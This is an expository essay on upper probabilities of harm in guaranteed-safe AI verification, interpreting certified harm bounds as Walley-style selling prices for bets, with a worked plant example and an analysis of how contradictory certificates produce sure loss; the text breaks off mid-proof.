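# The upper probability of harm as a betting commitment

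## Upper probabilities of harm and the bets used to interpret them

The upper probability of an event is the highest probability that any distribution in a given set assigns to it. The idea matters in AI safety when the event is some harm that an AI system might cause and nobody has good grounds for trusting one distribution over all the others. An upper probability of harm of .015 means that every distribution in the set gives harm a probability of .015 or less. The statistician Peter Walley also interpreted upper probabilities in terms of behaviour. On his account, a person's upper probability for an event is the price above which they are willing to sell a bet that pays 1 if the event occurs.

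### World models, safety specifications and verifiers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined a research agenda that aims to produce bounds on the probability of harm. They start from the premise that testing alone cannot supply such a bound. Testers can find failures, but finding none proves little. For example, OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got round its safeguards within a day of release. Dalrymple and colleagues want a proof instead, which needs three components.

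A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. Without one, a proof can cover only the system's outputs. An engineer could prove that a controller never opens a valve past 80 per cent, but not that nobody gets burned, because burns happen in the plant. A safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes count as harm. The verifier is the component or body that proves a bound on harm relative to the world model and the specification. It then issues a certificate, which states the bound in a form that other people can check without repeating the search for the proof.

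Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is Level 1. At Level 9, the verifier reports a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, meaning that the true probability is no higher. A proof that failure cannot happen is the special case where the bound is 0. Even this guarantee holds only relative to the world model, and they calculate how much errors in the model can weaken it. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A plan that provably meets the specification in the model then meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = .001 and ten steps, this is about .990, so a plan proved perfectly safe in the model could still fail in reality with a probability of nearly 1 per cent.

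Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest public effort of this kind that the sources describe. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists its budget as £59m. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, planned the programme around a "gatekeeper", an AI that would have to prove an upper bound on the probability of seriously unsafe consequences before another AI could act. The plan had changed by May 2026. In the revised programme thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, moves £18m from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof, and starts with cybersecurity. The tools should still express upper bounds on the probability of harm, among other specifications.

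### Why a verifier would use several distributions

The simplest world model gives one probability distribution over outcomes, so every mistake in that distribution affects the verifier's bound. Yu (2026), in the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy, since errors in observation, in the modelled dynamics or in the evaluation of plans can all lead to an unsafe decision. The problem is worse for rare harms. Because the records contain hardly any fires, two models can agree closely on ordinary days and still differ by a factor of five on the probability of a fire.

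For some parts of the world, no probability distribution is defensible, even with plenty of data. Human behaviour is the standard example. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could list a set of possible behaviours for each person, without weighting them, and that the verifier should have to show that the specification holds for every one. Dalrymple gives the general reason in a list of open questions for the ARIA programme, where he notes that not every space of possibilities comes with a probability measure, or even a natural definition of "uniform". Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. The formal definition of a world model in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows for this, because the model returns a set of distributions for each state and action, and that set can have one member or many.

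Philosophers similarly object that requiring a single number for a probability makes people claim a precision they do not have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses the example of how likely it is that global temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone might answer .75, but the evidence gives no reason to choose .75 over .75001.

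When a verifier works with a set of distributions, the probability of harm can differ from one to another. The largest value is the tightest upper bound that holds for every distribution in the set. A verifier could instead average the distributions, and Dalrymple and colleagues do allow a probability distribution over world models. But someone has to choose the weights, and if the evidence does not supply them, the average reflects that choice. Reporting the largest value also has a drawback, because a single pessimistic model, however far-fetched, fixes the bound for the whole set. Much of the judgement therefore goes into deciding which models to admit.

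### A plant with three world models

In a small example, an AI system runs an industrial plant, and each run ends in exactly one of three ways: a normal finish (N), a leak (L), or a fire (F). The safety specification counts both leaks and fires as harm, so the harm event H is "L or F". Three world models have passed whatever checks the verifier applied.

| | N | L | F | H (L or F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
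| Model 1 | .990 | .008 | .002 | .010 |
| Model 2 | .985 | .005 | .010 | .015 |
| Model 3 | .992 | .002 | .006 | .008 |
| Largest value | .992 | .008 | .010 | .015 |
| Smallest value | .985 | .002 | .002 | .008 |

It would take many runs to tell these models apart. A hundred runs in a row without harm would be unsurprising under any of them. If runs are independent, the probability of such a record is about 37 per cent under model 1, 22 per cent under model 2 and 45 per cent under model 3.

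The theory does not work with the three distributions alone but with a credal set, a closed, convex set of probability distributions that takes the place of a single one. "Convex" means that whenever two distributions belong to the set, so does every mixture of them. The smallest convex set containing the three models is their convex hull, which consists of all distributions of the form

$$p = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + w_3 p_3,$$

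where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Adding the mixtures does no harm to the bound. Under a mixture, the probability of H is .010w₁ + .015w₂ + .008w₃, an average of the three original values, and an average cannot fall outside the range of the numbers that go into it. Equal weights, for instance, give .011. The verifier can therefore check the three corners of the set and ignore its interior.

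Write $\mathcal{M}$ for this credal set. The upper probability of harm is the largest probability of H over $\mathcal{M}$, and the lower probability is the smallest:

$$\overline{P}(H) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{M}} p(H) = .015, \qquad \underline{P}(H) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{M}} p(H) = .008.$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens a credal set to a committee in which each distribution represents one member's opinion. Here, .015 is the probability of harm according to the most worried member, and .008 is the probability according to the least worried. The upper probability of an event equals 1 minus the lower probability that it doesn't happen, so saying that harm has a probability of at most .015 is the same as saying that a normal finish has a probability of at least .985.

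The highest probabilities of different harms may come from different distributions in the set. The upper probability of a leak, .008, comes from model 1, and that of a fire, .010, comes from model 2. The two add up to .018, but no distribution in the set gives harm a probability that high.

### Gambles and the harm ticket

So far, .015 describes only a set of distributions. To interpret it in Walley's theory as a statement about what someone is willing to do, we need something to trade.

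A gamble is a bounded payoff whose size depends on which outcome occurs. One gamble on the plant might pay nothing after a normal finish, 1 after a leak and 10 after a fire. Its expected value is .028 under model 1, .105 under model 2 and .062 under model 3. The gamble that matters most here is simpler: the harm ticket pays 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise. Its expected value under any distribution p is

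$$1 \times p(H) + 0 \times p(N) = p(H),$$

which is just the probability of harm. The largest probability of harm over the credal set is therefore also the largest expected value of the harm ticket over that set. This identity is what allows a probability bound and a price to be the same number.

The "1" on the ticket is one unit on a linear utility scale, where each further unit is worth the same to the agent, and not a sum of money. This keeps the agent's attitude to money from affecting the price. Someone who fully believes that harm has a probability below .015 might still refuse to sell, for £16,000, a ticket that could oblige them to pay out £1m, because losing a million would ruin them. The utility of money is close to linear when the stakes are small compared with what a person already has. Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, illustrates the theory with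 a game-show contestant who draws a ball from an urn for prizes of up to €10,000, and gives the contestant €50,000 of earlier winnings solely to make the linear scale believable.

### From one fair price to two

Probabilities were interpreted as betting prices before Walley's theory, and the classic form of this interpretation had no upper and lower values. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, whose main papers on the subject date from the 1930s, identified a person's degree of belief in an event with a fair price for a ticket on it. In *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, Wheeler explains that if your degree of belief is .7, you must be ready either to buy or to sell, for €0.70, a ticket that returns €1 if the event occurs, and your opponent chooses which. For the plant, under de Finetti's scheme, the harm ticket must have a single number, such as .010, .011 or .014, and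 the holder must be ready to buy or sell at it.

In 1961 the statistician C. A. B. Smith questioned the assumption behind this demand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix*, de Finetti had in effect supposed that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be happy to sell it at that price. Smith let the buying and selling prices differ. An agent could pay up to €0.30 for a ticket that pays €1 if the bet wins, sell the same ticket for €0.70 or more, and refuse to trade at prices in between. For the plant, the lower and upper probabilities of harm, .008 and .015, correspond to these two prices.

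De Finetti was not persuaded, and in 1962 he and the American statistician Leonard Savage published a counterexample. Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011) retell it in euros in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*. An agent may buy any of 200 tickets. One hundred of them, priced at €1, €2 and so on up to €100, each pay €100 if some event A occurs. The other hundred have the same prices and each pay €100 if A does not occur. An agent with the single probability .63 for A buys the 63 cheapest tickets on A and the 37 cheapest against it. Smith's agent, with a lower probability of .53 and an upper probability of .73, buys only the 53 cheapest on A and the 27 cheapest against it, and ends up with €90 less than the first agent whether or not A occurs.

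Vicig and Seidenfeld object that the example makes Smith's agent judge each ticket in isolation, and the arithmetic supports them. The agent has declined twenty tickets, ten on A and ten against, which together cost €910 and are certain to pay €1,000. The agent can see that this bundle is worth buying without having an opinion about A, and having two prices does not stop the agent from buying it.

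De Finetti and Savage had another doubt, which is harder to dismiss. They thought that an interval of prices records incomplete knowledge of a definite opinion and is not a new kind of uncertainty. They compared it to knowing only the longest and shortest sides of a triangle, whose area then lies between two limits but is still a single number. This seems right for parts of the plant. A given seal may well have a true leak rate, and the three models are guesses at it. The comparison seems less apt for what a tired operator will do when an alarm sounds. The verifier's position is the same either way, because it has not proved any upper bound below .015.

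Peter Williams made Smith's idea exact in a 1975 technical report that was not published until 2007. He extended the betting scheme to conditional bets and proved the envelope theorem. As stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem is that a person's buying prices meet a consistency condition, called coherence, exactly when they are the smallest expected values over some set of probability distributions. Selling prices correspond in the same way to the largest expected values. Walley's 1991 book, *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, built the full theory on this basis, with rules for extending, updating and combining such prices. Miranda credits it with including most other models of imprecise probability as special cases.

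The theorem connects the two literatures. If a verifier computes an upper probability of harm of .015 over a credal set, that number has the mathematical form of a selling price for the harm ticket, whether or not the verifier meant to trade. This doesn't yet mean that anyone is committed to selling at that price, so we still need to explain what someone who asserts ".015" commits to.

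## The price at which an agent would sell a bet on harm

On Walley's account, an agent whose upper probability of harm is .015 would sell the harm ticket at any price above .015. "Agent" here means anyone who trades on the plant's credal set, whether or not they built it.

The definition covers every gamble, not only tickets. Suppose the agent sells a gamble f for a price μ. They receive μ and must pay out whatever f pays, so the sale changes their wealth by μ − f. This change is itself a gamble, and it is a desirable gamble if the agent would accept it. The upper prevision of f is the infimum of the prices at which that is so:

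$$\overline{P}(f) = \inf\{\mu : \mu - f \text{ is desirable}\}.$$

The infimum of a set of prices is the largest number that lies above none of them. A buyer's wealth changes by f − μ instead, and the lower prevision is the supremum of the buying prices, the smallest number that lies below none of them:

$$\underline{P}(f) = \sup\{\mu : f - \mu \text{ is desirable}\}.$$

An upper probability is the special case where f pays 1 if an event occurs and 0 otherwise.

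### A ticket that pays 1,000

Let f be a ticket that pays 1,000 units on the linear utility scale if harm occurs and nothing otherwise. Its upper prevision is 1,000 × .015 = 15 and its lower prevision is 1,000 × .008 = 8.

Suppose a buyer offers 16. The seller keeps the 16 after a normal finish but pays out 1,000 after a leak or a fire, for a net loss of 984. The seller's expected gain is 16 − 1,000p(H), which is 6 under model 1, 1 under model 2 and 8 under model 3. The lowest expected gain in the credal set occurs at one of these three corners, so the gain is at least 1 in expectation throughout the set. An agent who trades on the set accepts a gamble when its expected value is positive under every member, and so accepts this one.

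| Price | Seller's expected gain, model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | What the agent would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 | 1 | 8 | Sell |
| 15 | 5 | 0 | 7 | Nothing promised |
| 12 | 2 | −3 | 4 | Nothing promised |
| 8 | −2 | −7 | 0 | Nothing promised |
| 7 | −3 | −8 | −1 | Buy |

A buyer's expected gains are the same numbers with the signs reversed. At a price of 7, the buyer loses 7 after a normal finish and gains 993 after harm, and the expected gain is again at least 1 under every model.

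The seller who took 16 has an expected gain of 1 but still loses 984 if a fire breaks out. That loss wouldn't show that 16 was a bad price.

Walley (1996) argues in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* that the prices are enough to justify all the theory's rules, so the .015 in the table doesn't have to be an upper limit on a precise but unknown probability of harm. He calls that reading the Bayesian sensitivity analysis interpretation and rejects it as a general account, because in most problems nobody can give a useful meaning to the underlying precise value. He grants that an unknown precise probability exists in some cases, and says that the prices still make sense there. This is a good answer to de Finetti and Savage's comparison with the triangle, because an agent can quote a price for a ticket whether or not the events behind it have true rates.

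Walley also admits that buying and selling gambles is somewhat artificial. He uses it because it gives the numbers a simple meaning, and he expects the same numbers to guide more ordinary decisions. The price doesn't have to express a personal opinion either. He says the evidence alone may determine it in some problems, which makes the idea easier to apply to a software verifier.

### Trading at exactly 15

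According to Miranda, the agent accepts any price above the upper prevision, which is 15 here, but the theory does not specify whether the agent would sell at exactly that price. In the table, the seller's expected gain at 15 is 5 under model 1, 0 under model 2 and 7 under model 3, so a seller who wants a positive expectation under every model would decline. Some versions of the theory use a slightly larger class of "almost desirable" gambles, which includes the sale at 15, but the upper prevision is the same in those versions.

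The endpoint matters most when the bound is 0, which is what a verifier reports when it has proved that harm cannot happen in the world model. An agent who adopts that bound would sell the ticket for any positive price, even .01. If the bound also committed them to trade at 0, they would have to give the ticket away, which could never gain them anything and would cost them 1,000 if the world model turned out to be wrong. *The Smith-Walley Interpretation of Subjective Probability* (Wagner, 2007) makes the corresponding point about probability 1. On Smith's and Walley's reading, a person can give probability 1 to something that might turn out false without becoming vulnerable to a "weak Dutch book", a set of bets that can lose but cannot win. In practice this helps the agent little, since with a bound of 0 they must still sell for .01.

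### Selling a harm ticket and buying a no-harm ticket

Let g be the no-harm ticket, which pays 1,000 after a normal finish and nothing after a leak or a fire. Since exactly one of the two tickets pays, g = 1,000 − f. Someone who buys g for 1,000 − μ changes their wealth by

$$g - (1{,}000 - \mu) = (1{,}000 - f) - 1{,}000 + \mu = \mu - f,$$

which is also the change from selling f for μ. For instance, selling the harm ticket for 16 and buying the no-harm ticket for 984 both bring in 16 after a normal finish and cost 984 after harm. An agent who would do one should therefore do the other. If we write α for the price of the no-harm ticket, so that μ = 1,000 − α, the definition gives

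$$\overline{P}(f) = \inf\{1{,}000 - \alpha : g - \alpha \text{ is desirable}\} = 1{,}000 - \underline{P}(g).$$

For the plant, this is 15 = 1,000 − 985. Dividing by 1,000 gives the same relation between upper and lower probabilities that follows from the credal set, but this derivation uses only prices.

For gambles in general, selling f for μ is the same as buying −f for −μ, and so

$$\overline{P}(f) = -\underline{P}(-f).$$

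This relation is called conjugacy. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (de Cooman, Quaeghebeur and Miranda, 2009) points out that theorists need to prove results only for buying prices, because each one converts directly into a result about selling prices.

Conjugacy also gives a more natural description of the commitment, as a bet on safety. An agent who accepts an upper probability of .015 for harm would pay any price below 985 for a ticket that pays 1,000 if the plant finishes normally.

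### Prices between 8 and 15

If someone offers to trade at 12, the agent has not committed to buy or sell. The seller's expected gain is positive under models 1 and 3 and negative under model 2, and the buyer's has the opposite sign in each case. Walley says either course may be reasonable. De Cooman and colleagues see this freedom as the main advantage of separate buying and selling prices over de Finetti's single fair price.

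An agent who has made no promise about selling at 12 is undecided at that price, which is different from being indifferent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a small improvement to one option settles the choice for a person who values both equally, but need not settle it for a person who is undecided. If the agent were indifferent about selling at 12, an offer of 12.50 would persuade them to sell. Here it wouldn't, because selling at 12.50 still has an expected loss of 2.50 under model 2.

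An agent who refuses to trade at 12 may be passing up a good bet. But Vicig and Seidenfeld observe that if the ticket is the only thing on offer, the agent gives up no sure gain. Either side of the trade can lose. Someone who has to take one side needs a rule for choosing in addition to the two prices.

The certificate that harm has a probability of at most .015 covers even less than the table, because a certified upper bound commits the agent only to a selling price. The buying price of 8 comes from the credal set, and someone who has seen only the certificate doesn't know it. As far as they know, the lower probability of harm could be 0, in which case the agent would not promise to buy the harm ticket at any positive price.

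### Looser bounds and incomplete models

A verifier might be able to prove only that the probability of harm is at most .020, even though the largest value in the credal set is .015. Proof methods often have to round upwards to remain sound. The looser bound commits an agent to selling the ticket, which pays 1,000 if harm occurs, at any price above 20. The tighter bound commits the agent to selling at any price above 15, which includes every price above 20. The vacuous bound of 1 commits the agent only to selling for more than 1,000, which anyone would do because the seller never has to pay out more than that.

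Whether an agent with a bound of .020 would accept an offer of 18 depends on how we read the model of the agent's dispositions. Walley distinguishes two readings. On an exhaustive reading, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the model captures all and only the agent's dispositions to bet, so the agent would be unwilling to sell at 18. On a non-exhaustive reading, the model lists some of the bets that the agent would accept, but there may be others, so the agent might or might not sell at 18.

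Walley thinks that most models are non-exhaustive, meaning that the limits they give could be narrowed. Similarly, we can say that Aristotle lived between 400 and 300 BC without claiming that he was born and died in exactly those years, and a historian could narrow the range. Walley uses this example to answer the complaint that a theory with two numbers demands twice as much precision as a theory with one, pointing out that rough limits are easier to give than an exact value. He adds that narrowing the limits need not produce a single number, just as better research would never shrink Aristotle's lifetime to a single moment.

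For certificates, the non-exhaustive reading seems clearly right. A proof that harm has a probability of at most .020 does not rule out a smaller bound. Suppose the verifier issues the .020 certificate in March and, with a better method, a .015 certificate in June. On the exhaustive reading the two conflict, because an agent following the first would refuse to sell at 18 and an agent following the second would accept. On the non-exhaustive reading the June certificate adds to the prices at which the agent will sell, and the March certificate remains correct.

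### Maaß's objection about short selling

Maaß (2005), in *On Coherent Variability Measures and Conditioning*, objects to calling the upper prevision a selling price, because people usually sell things they own. Someone who owns a harm ticket and sells it for 16 has no further stake in what happens at the plant. Someone who sells a ticket for 16 without owning one must pay 1,000 if harm occurs, which traders would call short selling. Maaß argues that since the definition of a buying price assumes an agent with no holdings, the definition of the upper prevision must assume the same, which makes it a short-selling price.

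This is correct as a point about wording, and it is harmless. An agent who backs a bound on harm issues harm tickets rather than holding them, much as an insurer issues policies, and Maaß notes that Walley's 1991 book compares upper previsions to the rates set by bookmakers. But Maaß also makes the deeper claim that whether an offer is acceptable depends on what the agent already holds.

His example has two possible states, 0 and 1, and an agent so cautious that they value each gamble at its worst payoff. The agent already holds a gamble, X, and somebody offers them another, Y. For example, the payoffs could be as follows.

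| | State 0 | State 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X, which the agent holds | −1 | 1 |
| Y, which the agent could add | 1.1 | −.9 |
| X and Y together | .1 | .1 |

Taken alone, Y could lose .9, so it isn't desirable and the agent turns it down. Yet accepting it would have left them with a certain .1. Maaß infers that the agent strictly prefers X to a certain .1. If the same agent had started with nothing, they would have preferred the .1. He concludes that "desirable" should apply to the total position that an agent would like to have, and that an agent who holds X should accept Y whenever

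$$\underline{P}(X + Y) \geq \underline{P}(X).$$

Applied to the plant, his rule gives two selling prices for the same ticket, depending on whether the agent already owns it. Suppose an operator already owns the 1,000 harm ticket as a kind of insurance. Its lower prevision is 8, so the operator gains by selling it for any certain sum above 8 and would accept 12. An agent who doesn't own a ticket is not committed to selling one below 15.

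The usual reply is that the theory prices changes in wealth, not total positions. Miranda's survey uses this idea to justify conjugacy, and its game show example happens to fit Maaß's case. The contestant, Jack, has drawn a ball without seeing its colour and can sell the unknown prize to the runner-up, Kate. Although Jack owns what he is selling, the sale changes his wealth by Kate's payment minus the prize, just as it would for someone who sold the same gamble short. On a linear utility scale, a given change is worth the same from any starting point, so one price can serve for both sellers.

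This reply explains what the definition means, but it does not answer Maaß's example, where the agent's holdings do seem to matter. I think the weak step is his inference from refusal to preference. An agent who has not promised to accept Y has not thereby declared that X is better than a certain .1. In state 1, keeping X pays .9 more than the exchange would, so an agent with no idea which state will occur can reasonably be undecided. If they start with nothing and must choose between X and a certain .1, the difference between the options is again Y, so they are still undecided and their preferences have not reversed. This way of comparing gambles leaves the agent free to accept Y when Y improves the worst case, although Maaß rejects it on the grounds that it bars them from doing so.

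Even if we adopt Maaß's rule, the commitment to sell above 15 survives. Maaß shows that any gamble acceptable to an agent with no holdings remains acceptable whatever they hold. The reason is that the smallest expected value of two gambles together is never less than the sum of their smallest expected values taken separately:

$$\underline{P}(X + Y) \geq \underline{P}(X) + \underline{P}(Y).$$

Selling a harm ticket at 16 has a smallest expected value of 1, so adding the sale to any existing position raises that position's value by at least 1. Holdings can make further trades acceptable, as they do for the operator at 12, but they cannot make an acceptable trade unacceptable. On Maaß's rule, an agent who has already sold one harm ticket still has a threshold of 15 for selling a second. His objection therefore counts against the exhaustive reading, on which a selling price of 15 implies refusal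 at 12. It does not count against the promise to sell at 16, at least while the linear scale holds and nobody is selling so many tickets that a payout would ruin them.

### Williamson's objection about measuring belief

The philosopher Jon Williamson doubts that a one-sided price measures belief at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that a person may refuse every bet except at odds they consider extremely favourable, which reveals nothing about their degrees of belief. For example, a seller who thinks harm has a probability of .010 might ask 40 for the 1,000 ticket because they like a large margin, and another who thinks the probability is .039 might ask the same price.

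De Finetti's two-sided scheme prevents this overpricing. Under the rule described in Bradley (2022), *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, if you turn down a bet on an event at some rate, you must accept a bet against it at any higher rate. Someone who thinks the ticket is worth only 10 but names 40 as their single price must therefore also be ready to buy it at 39, so they do best to name 10. One-sided betting lacks this rule, so there is no penalty for asking too much.

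Smith responded by dropping this clause. Walley calls the demand for one rate the "dogma of precision" and finds none of the arguments for it compelling. In his example, you know only that an urn contains coloured balls, so you could not justify any exact probability that the first ball drawn will be red.

Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, uses a different urn, with 30 red and 70 yellow marbles, to show when the clause is reasonable. Someone who won't pay more than .30 for a ticket that pays 1 on red should be happy to sell that ticket for .31, because their refusal to pay more rests on good evidence about the proportions. Now suppose the other 70 marbles are yellow and blue in an unknown mixture. A very cautious person might pay nothing for a ticket on yellow, as there may be no yellow marbles. It doesn't follow that they should sell that ticket for .10,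 because all 70 may be yellow. Their lack of evidence about the mixture is a reason to refuse both to buy and to sell.

Bradley also doubts that forced choices reveal what people think. Suppose the rules allowed only the prices 0 and 1. A person who wanted to avoid a sure loss would have to bet as though every event were either certain or impossible, even if they had intermediate degrees of belief.

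These replies show that a compulsory single price can misrepresent belief, but not that a voluntary selling price represents it accurately, and Williamson is right on that point. But two-sided prices have a similar weakness in practice. According to Vicig and Seidenfeld, de Finetti and Savage conceded that nobody is willing to accept all the bets the idealised scheme requires.

The inaccuracy that Williamson describes is tolerable in a safety bound because it only raises the seller's price above what they think the ticket is worth. A seller who adds a margin commits to less than they could have. The person who asks for 40 and thinks the ticket is worth 10 will honour every sale above 40. Other people can rely on that promise without knowing the seller's degree of belief, but they cannot infer from a high bound that the plant is dangerous, because a bound of .040 may come from a hazardous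 plant or from a crude proof about a safe one.

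## Avoiding sure loss: when several harm bounds contradict each other

Suppose two teams audit the plant separately. The first uses only model 1 and certifies that the probability of harm is at most .010. The second uses only model 2 and certifies that the probability of a normal finish is at most .985. An upper bound on a normal finish is also a lower bound on harm, which a regulator might want in order to show that the plant needs more protection. Neither team has miscalculated, since each bound is the probability that its model gives. But an operator who adopts both bounds as selling prices is certain to lose money.

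The first bound commits the operator to selling the harm ticket for any price above .010, such as .011. The second commits them to selling a no-harm ticket, which pays 1 after a normal finish, for .986. A buyer who takes both tickets pays .997. Exactly one of the tickets pays out, so the operator owes 1 and loses .003 whatever happens at the plant. The two bounds add up to .995, so the buyer can bring the loss as close to .005 as they like by offering prices closer to the bounds.

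This is a sure loss, meaning that the agent accepts each transaction but loses money on the combination whatever happens. By conjugacy, selling the no-harm ticket for .986 is the same as buying the harm ticket for .014, so the operator is buying the harm ticket for .014 and selling it for .011.

### The condition for upper previsions

Suppose an agent has stated upper previsions for some gambles, and a buyer chooses a finite number of them, f₁ to fₙ, and a quantity λᵢ ≥ 0 of each. At the stated prices, the agent gains λᵢ times the price of fᵢ and pays out λᵢ times whatever fᵢ pays. The upper previsions avoid sure loss if, for every such choice of gambles and quantities,

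$$\sup_{\omega} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \left[\overline{P}(f_i) - f_i(\omega)\right] \geq 0,$$

where ω ranges over the possible outcomes. The supremum is the agent's gain in the outcome that suits them best. If even that is negative, the agent loses in every outcome. For the operator, one ticket of each kind gives .995 − 1 = −.005 after a normal finish, a leak or a fire, so the two bounds fail.

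The formula uses the exact prices, although the agent has promised to sell only above them. This makes no difference when the condition fails. If the agent's best outcome is a loss of .005, the buyer can add .002 to the total payment and the agent will still lose at least .003.

If the best outcome is exactly 0, the prices still avoid sure loss. For example, bounds of .015 on harm and .985 on a normal finish pass because the two tickets bring in 1 and pay out 1. In *Weak Dutch Books with Imprecise Previsions*, Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig (2017) study such borderline cases and find that they tend to make the prices locally precise. In this example, .015 is the only probability of harm that satisfies both bounds.

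The opponent cannot choose negative quantities, because the agent has promised only to sell. In de Finetti's scheme the opponent could choose either sign and so had more packages to try. It is therefore easier to avoid sure loss with separate buying and selling prices than with single fair prices. Bradley illustrates this with the urn of red, yellow and blue marbles. If a single-price rule forced the cautious person to sell tickets on yellow and on blue for .10 each, and they also sold a ticket on red for .40, they would collect .60 and always pay out 1.

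### Adding and scaling transactions

The condition assumes that the agent will accept a package if they accept its parts. Miranda derives it by assuming that positive linear combinations of acceptable transactions are acceptable and that no agent accepts a transaction that loses in every outcome. He also assumes that anyone who accepts a transaction would accept one that pays more in every outcome. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, splits the assumption about combinations into two axioms. Any positive multiple of a desirable gamble is desirable, and the sum of two desirable gambles is desirable.

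An operator who rejected addition could avoid the sure loss. After selling the harm ticket for .011, they could refuse .986 for the no-harm ticket. But then .985 would no longer be their selling price for that ticket, because they would honour it only until they had sold something else. Nobody could rely on that price without knowing their other dealings.

An agent who trades on a credal set does not need to defend addition separately, for the reason given in the reply to Maaß. The operator cannot use this argument, because their prices come from two certificates that may not be based on a single credal set. The linear utility scale gives some support to both axioms, but whether it justifies scaling without limit is a harder question, which arises when stakes are large.

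Whether anyone faces a sure loss also depends on who sells the tickets. If the first team sold the harm ticket for .011 and the second sold the no-harm ticket for .986, neither would be certain to lose. After a normal finish, the first team would be up .011 and the second down .014. After harm, the first would be down .989 and the second up .986. Together they would lose .003 either way. The contradiction is therefore a problem for anyone who relies on both certificates, but each team can consistently stand by its own.

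Miranda, Troffaes and Destercke (2014), in *A geometric and game-theoretic study of the conjunction of possibility measures*, analyse contradictory bounds from different experts. They combine two experts' opinions by taking the smaller upper probability for each event. Their simplest example has two possible outcomes. One expert gives the first outcome an upper probability of .5, and the other gives the second an upper probability of .3. Each expert's bounds are consistent on their own, but together they allow the two outcomes a total probability of at most .8, when the total must be 1.

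### Three auditors and the limits of pairwise checks

Comparing certificates two at a time would have caught the operator's mistake, but it does not catch every contradiction. Suppose the plant has three subsystems (cooling, power and control) and exactly one of them will be the first to fail. Three auditors each study a different pair of subsystems, and each certifies a probability of at most .6 that the first failure will be in their pair. The table gives the seller's gain from selling a ticket on each pair for .6.

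| Ticket sold for .6 | Cooling fails first | Power fails first | Control fails first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling or power | −.4 | −.4 | .6 |
| Power or control | .6 | −.4 | −.4 |
| Cooling or control | −.4 | .6 | −.4 |
| All three tickets | −.2 | −.2 | −.2 |

Each subsystem belongs to two of the pairs, so two tickets always pay. The seller collects 1.8 and pays out 2.

Any two of the certificates are compatible. For example, suppose the first failure is in cooling with probability .4, power with probability .2 and control with probability .4. Then "cooling or power" and "power or control" each have probability .6, which their auditors allow, while "cooling or control" has probability .8, which exceeds the third bound. By symmetry, the other pairs of certificates are compatible too. All three cannot hold together because each implies a probability of at least .4 for the subsystem outside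 its pair, and these probabilities would add up to at least 1.2.

Checking the certificates in larger groups can still miss a contradiction. Suppose there are ten subsystems and ten auditors, and each auditor certifies a probability of at most .89 that the first failure is outside one particular subsystem, a different one for each auditor. Each certificate then implies a probability of at least .11 that the first failure is in that subsystem. Any nine of these lower bounds add up to .99, so a reviewer who tested every group of nine would find no contradiction, but all ten add up to 1.10, which is more than the total probability of 1.

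Pairwise checks are enough in some special cases. *Information algebras in the theory of imprecise probabilities* (2021) gives one for assessments that each concern a group of variables. If the groups fit together in a tree, and any two assessments agree about the variables they share, then all the assessments are compatible. This would apply to three auditors whose responsibilities form a chain, such as pumps and valves, valves and sensors, and sensors and alarms. It would not apply if the third auditor covered sensors and pumps instead, because the responsibilities would then form a loop.

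Bounds can also pass more elaborate local tests and still contradict each other in this way. An imprecise copula is a pair of lower and upper bounds on how two uncertain quantities depend on each other, and the bounds must satisfy certain inequalities. *Dense alternating sign matrices and imprecise copulas* (2026) constructs pairs that satisfy all these inequalities but do not avoid sure loss, because no single pattern of dependence fits between the bounds. The construction works on a grid of any size from 17 upwards.

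### Avoiding sure loss and satisfying every bound

In both examples, no probability distribution could satisfy the bounds that led to a sure loss. In general, a finite set of bounds on a finite set of outcomes avoids sure loss exactly when at least one probability distribution satisfies them all. Martin (2022), in *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics*, states the result for upper probabilities and illustrates it with four possible outcomes. Someone who sells a $1 ticket on each outcome for $0.20 collects $0.80 and always pays out $1, and no distribution can give all four outcomes a probability of .2 or less.

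One half of the proof is short. Suppose a distribution p satisfies every bound, so that the expected value of each fᵢ under p is at most its upper prevision. Then for any quantities λᵢ ≥ 0,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \left[\overline{P}(f_i) - E_p(f_i)\right] \geq 0.$$

The left-hand side is the seller's expected gain from the whole package under p. A package that lost in every outcome would have a negative expected gain, so no such package exists.

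For the other half, we start from bounds that avoid sure loss and look for a distribution that satisfies them.

1. Write each sale as a list of gains, one for each outcome, like a row of the auditors' table. We can treat each list as a point in a space with one axis per outcome. The packages that a buyer can assemble form a cone in this space, and the sure losses form the region where every coordinate is negative.
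2. Since the bounds avoid sure loss, the cone and the region do not meet. Both are convex, so a flat surface through the origin separates them. In other words, there are numbers q(ω), not all zero, for which the sum of q(ω)g(ω) over the outcomes is at least 0 for every package g in the cone and at most 0 for every sure loss g.
3. None of these numbers can be negative. If q(ω) were negative for some outcome, a sure loss that was huge in that outcome and tiny in the others would make the sum positive.
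4. Divide the numbers by their total to get a probability distribution p. Each single sale belongs to the cone, so its expected gain under p is at least 0:

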